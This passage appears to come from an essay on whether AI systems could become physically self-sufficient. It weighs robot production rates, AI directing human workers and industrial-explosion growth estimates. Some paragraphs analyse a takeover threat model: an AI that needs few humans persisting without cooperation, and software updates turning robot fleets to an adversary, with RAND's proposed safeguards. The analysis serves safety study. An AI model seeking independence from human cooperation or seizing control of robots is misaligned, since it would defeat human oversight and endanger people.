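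By comparison, there are five million industrial robots. In the PhAIL test, people moved items a quarter as fast when operating a robot as they did by hand. A robot working at that pace around the clock would do 42 hours of human work a week, about as much as one employee. At that rate, five million robots would do the work of five million people, or about 1% of the total. At full human speed, they would do the work of 21 million, or 4%.

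Even these percentages are too high, because most of the robots are bolted to factory floors and already in use. The 530 million people do the work that the robots aren't already doing. Moving welding arms from car plants to repair power stations wouldn't reduce the amount of human work needed, even if the arms could do the repairs.

Humanoid robots could at least move to where the work is. Makers shipped just over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, a rate of about 50,000 a year. The table shows how long it would take to build useful numbers of them if production kept growing at a steady rate and no robot wore out.

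| Yearly production doubles every | Ten million built by | A hundred million built by |
|---|---|---|
| Year | The 8th year | The 11th year |
| Two years | The 13th year | The 20th year |

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots, which fits these rates. He disagrees with Cotra mostly about when those years begin, because he doesn't think a good enough prototype exists. If he's right, the robots shipped in 2026 don't mark the start of that period.

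Wear matters less when production is growing fast. If production doubles every year and robots last three years, the stock is only an eighth smaller than if they lasted for ever, because most of the robots are new. Once growth stops, a third of the robots need replacing every year.

### People as the hands

Because there are so few suitable robots, an AI system that needed physical work done soon would have to rely on people. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, predicts a first stage in which people do the physical work while AI systems plan it, watch through phones or other sensors, and tell each worker what to do next. It predicts that robot factories that need no people will come later, followed eventually by machines too small to see.

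Forethought estimates that the first stage could multiply physical output by about ten. Workers would become twice as productive, better organisation would triple output, and the number of manual workers would double as people lost their office jobs. The factors come from comparing average workers and firms with the best ones. But some firms do well because they have better machines or easier products, and other firms can't get those from advice, so the factor of three for organisation may be too high.

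People outnumber industrial robots by more than a hundred to one, which supports Forethought's order of events. Whether AI can direct people well is less certain. In Project Fetch, Claude's help roughly halved the time beginners took to program a robot, which is encouraging, but the task involved little manual work. At Genentech, experts had to explain to Claude that bubbles in a sample were causing its errors.

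Cotra and Lee both think an AI population supported by directed human workers is possible well before full self-sufficiency, but they disagree about how many people it would take. Cotra imagines millions of robots and perhaps only thousands of people doing peripheral unskilled jobs. Lee thinks tens of millions of people is more realistic, because so many jobs have to be done in a particular place. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

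Some arithmetic supports Lee on this point. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so a thousand people can fill only about 240 posts. Making a modern chip depends on far more mines, chemical plants, ports and substations than that. A travelling repair crew could cover several sites if the work can wait, but a flooded mine or a burning transformer needs immediate attention.

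The number of people an AI system needs also matters for safety. A system that needs tens of millions can't keep going without broad human cooperation, while one that needs a few hundred might keep going with very little cooperation.

### How easily could someone build the missing machines?

Binder (2026) argues in the AI Frontiers essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that building the machinery is fairly easy once there is an AI to run it. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and he doesn't think current systems are close to it.

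He points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. He also notes that amputees farm and weld using hooks with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. He thinks the reason nobody has built good general-purpose machines is that nothing could control them.

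The hooks are good evidence against the claim that physical work needs a human hand. They do less to address worries about durability, and a person with a hook still has a human arm, sense of balance and brain. Binder says outright that the factories and machines for automated production don't exist yet.

To estimate how fast such an industry could grow, Binder uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If an economy put all its steel, electricity and machine tools into building more steel mills, power stations and machine-tool factories, the industry that is hardest to expand would limit the growth of the rest. In the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann found a way to calculate the fastest rate at which every part can grow together. With robots and computer chips in place of workers, Binder estimates that output would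 double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays.

Today's economy can't grow like that because new factories would have no workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what it produces. Binder also assumes 2017 production methods and no new science. During the build-up, electricity generation would still take about four years to double, and robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years.

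Forethought gets a similar rate using simpler methods. The value added by American manufacturing in 2022 was about half the value of its buildings and machines. If all of it went into new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought then allows for better management by AI and estimates a doubling time of about one year for robots. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years.

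The difference between a doubling time of one year and one of six could explain much of the disagreement about dates. Five million robots would have to multiply about a hundredfold to match the 530 million people who do physical work in industry. That takes between six and seven doublings, or about seven years at Forethought's rate and 40 at the recent one. These results are close to Cotra's and Lee's forecasts of ten and 50 years, although they didn't get their dates this way and an AI population wouldn't need to replace all of industry.

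Both growth estimates depend on robots that work as well as people. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night in place of labor that costs $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. At a quarter of human speed it takes 24 weeks, not counting charging time, repairs and model fees. Forethought's example is a $100,000 humanoid that replaces workers on $40,000 a year. It assumes that the robot does six times as much as a worker, three times from working around the clock and a further doubling from good direction by AI, so it pays for itself in five months. If the robot worked four times more slowly, as people did when operating a robot arm in PhAIL, it would take 20 months. At the pace of PhAIL's best controller, which was 21 times slower than a person's hands, it would take almost nine years, and the robot would probably wear out before then.

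Binder and Forethought describe a kind of growth that starts once robot control is about as good as a person's. Current robots don't have that level of control, so they can't start that growth.

### Specialised machines and rare jobs

The engineer Eric Drexler rejects the idea that humanoid robots will build more humanoids. In AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*, he argues that humanoids are too costly, clumsy and slow for mass production, where simpler machines already do most of the work. If a product needs 1,000 separate motions, a line of 1,000 devices that each make one motion can produce as much as 1,000 general-purpose robots working at the same speed. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times as fast, the line makes 1,000 times as much per dollar.

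Drexler thinks AI will help most by designing those devices. AI systems would design machines that existing machine tools and 3D printers can make, and products that those machines can make. Engineering would then be scarcer than robot bodies. The ratios in his example are illustrative, but the five million industrial robots, most of them fixed arms doing one job, are good evidence for the general point. Binder agrees that the machines won't necessarily look like people.

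Specialised machines make the low number of humanoids less important, but they don't remove the need for repairs. Drexler considers the assembly and adjustment of unusual machines one of the hardest things to automate and one of the least important, because it happens rarely. This is right if the aim is to save labour, since a job that takes one hour a month hardly affects the wage bill. But if nobody can do that job, the production line stops within a month, and an AI population that depends on the line isn't self-sufficient.

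Binder's answer to the problem of the last few jobs has the same limit. If machines do 19 of every 20 tasks, he says, the existing workers can concentrate on the twentieth, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. This is a sound reply to the claim that the last 5% of tasks would prevent growth, provided that workers can move to where they are needed. But the economy in his example depends on people throughout that growth, and even at 20 times today's size it could stop if they left.

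For this reason, Lee watches humanoids in particular. He expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job with a cheap fixed machine and hire somebody to carry parts to it and repair it. If specialised robots spread quickly but humanoids don't, he would conclude that people still do something machines can't. Cotra thinks more of the shrinking could come from specialised robots, and she mentions tiny, partly biological machines as another possible route. Existing machines don't show whether that route would work. Lee doesn't rule it out, but he thinks it could take decades to develop.

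### If capable robots become common

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if the missing machines became available. They warn that a single software update could make millions of robots serve an adversary. Isola makes a similar point more enthusiastically, saying that an update could connect existing robots to a general-purpose model.

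The worst cases that Vermeer and colleagues describe require both AGI and robots that move freely, handle objects well and carry powerful computers. Their count of machines that an AI could control includes cars, drones and household robots, few of which have all three abilities. Today's robot vacuum cleaners can't grasp objects, factory arms are fixed in place, and most new humanoids are used to greet visitors. So this count isn't evidence that a general robot workforce already exists for an AI to control.

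But a fleet that isn't self-sufficient can still be dangerous. Causing damage takes less skill than repairing it, and a fault in shared software can affect thousands of machines at once, as the stalled taxis in San Francisco showed on a small scale. Vermeer and colleagues also warn that if robots take over most repair work, too few trained people may be left to restore power or transport when the robots fail.

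They recommend giving each robot only the abilities its job requires, because a hacked vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Other options include limiting speed and force, allowing software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, and keeping robots out of the most sensitive sites. They admit that such limits make robots less useful and that a ban would be hard to enforce. If Drexler is right about costs, factories will mostly choose specialised machines anyway. Limits are a bigger drawback for repair robots, which are useful because they can go anywhere and handle whatever they find.

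Limiting a robot's onboard computing power may protect less than the paper suggests, because a model in a data centre can send commands to a robot that has very little. The proposal to let mobile robots receive wireless signals only from authorised controllers addresses this more directly. An owner could still connect a robot to a distant AI model, but anyone else would have to get past the robot's security.
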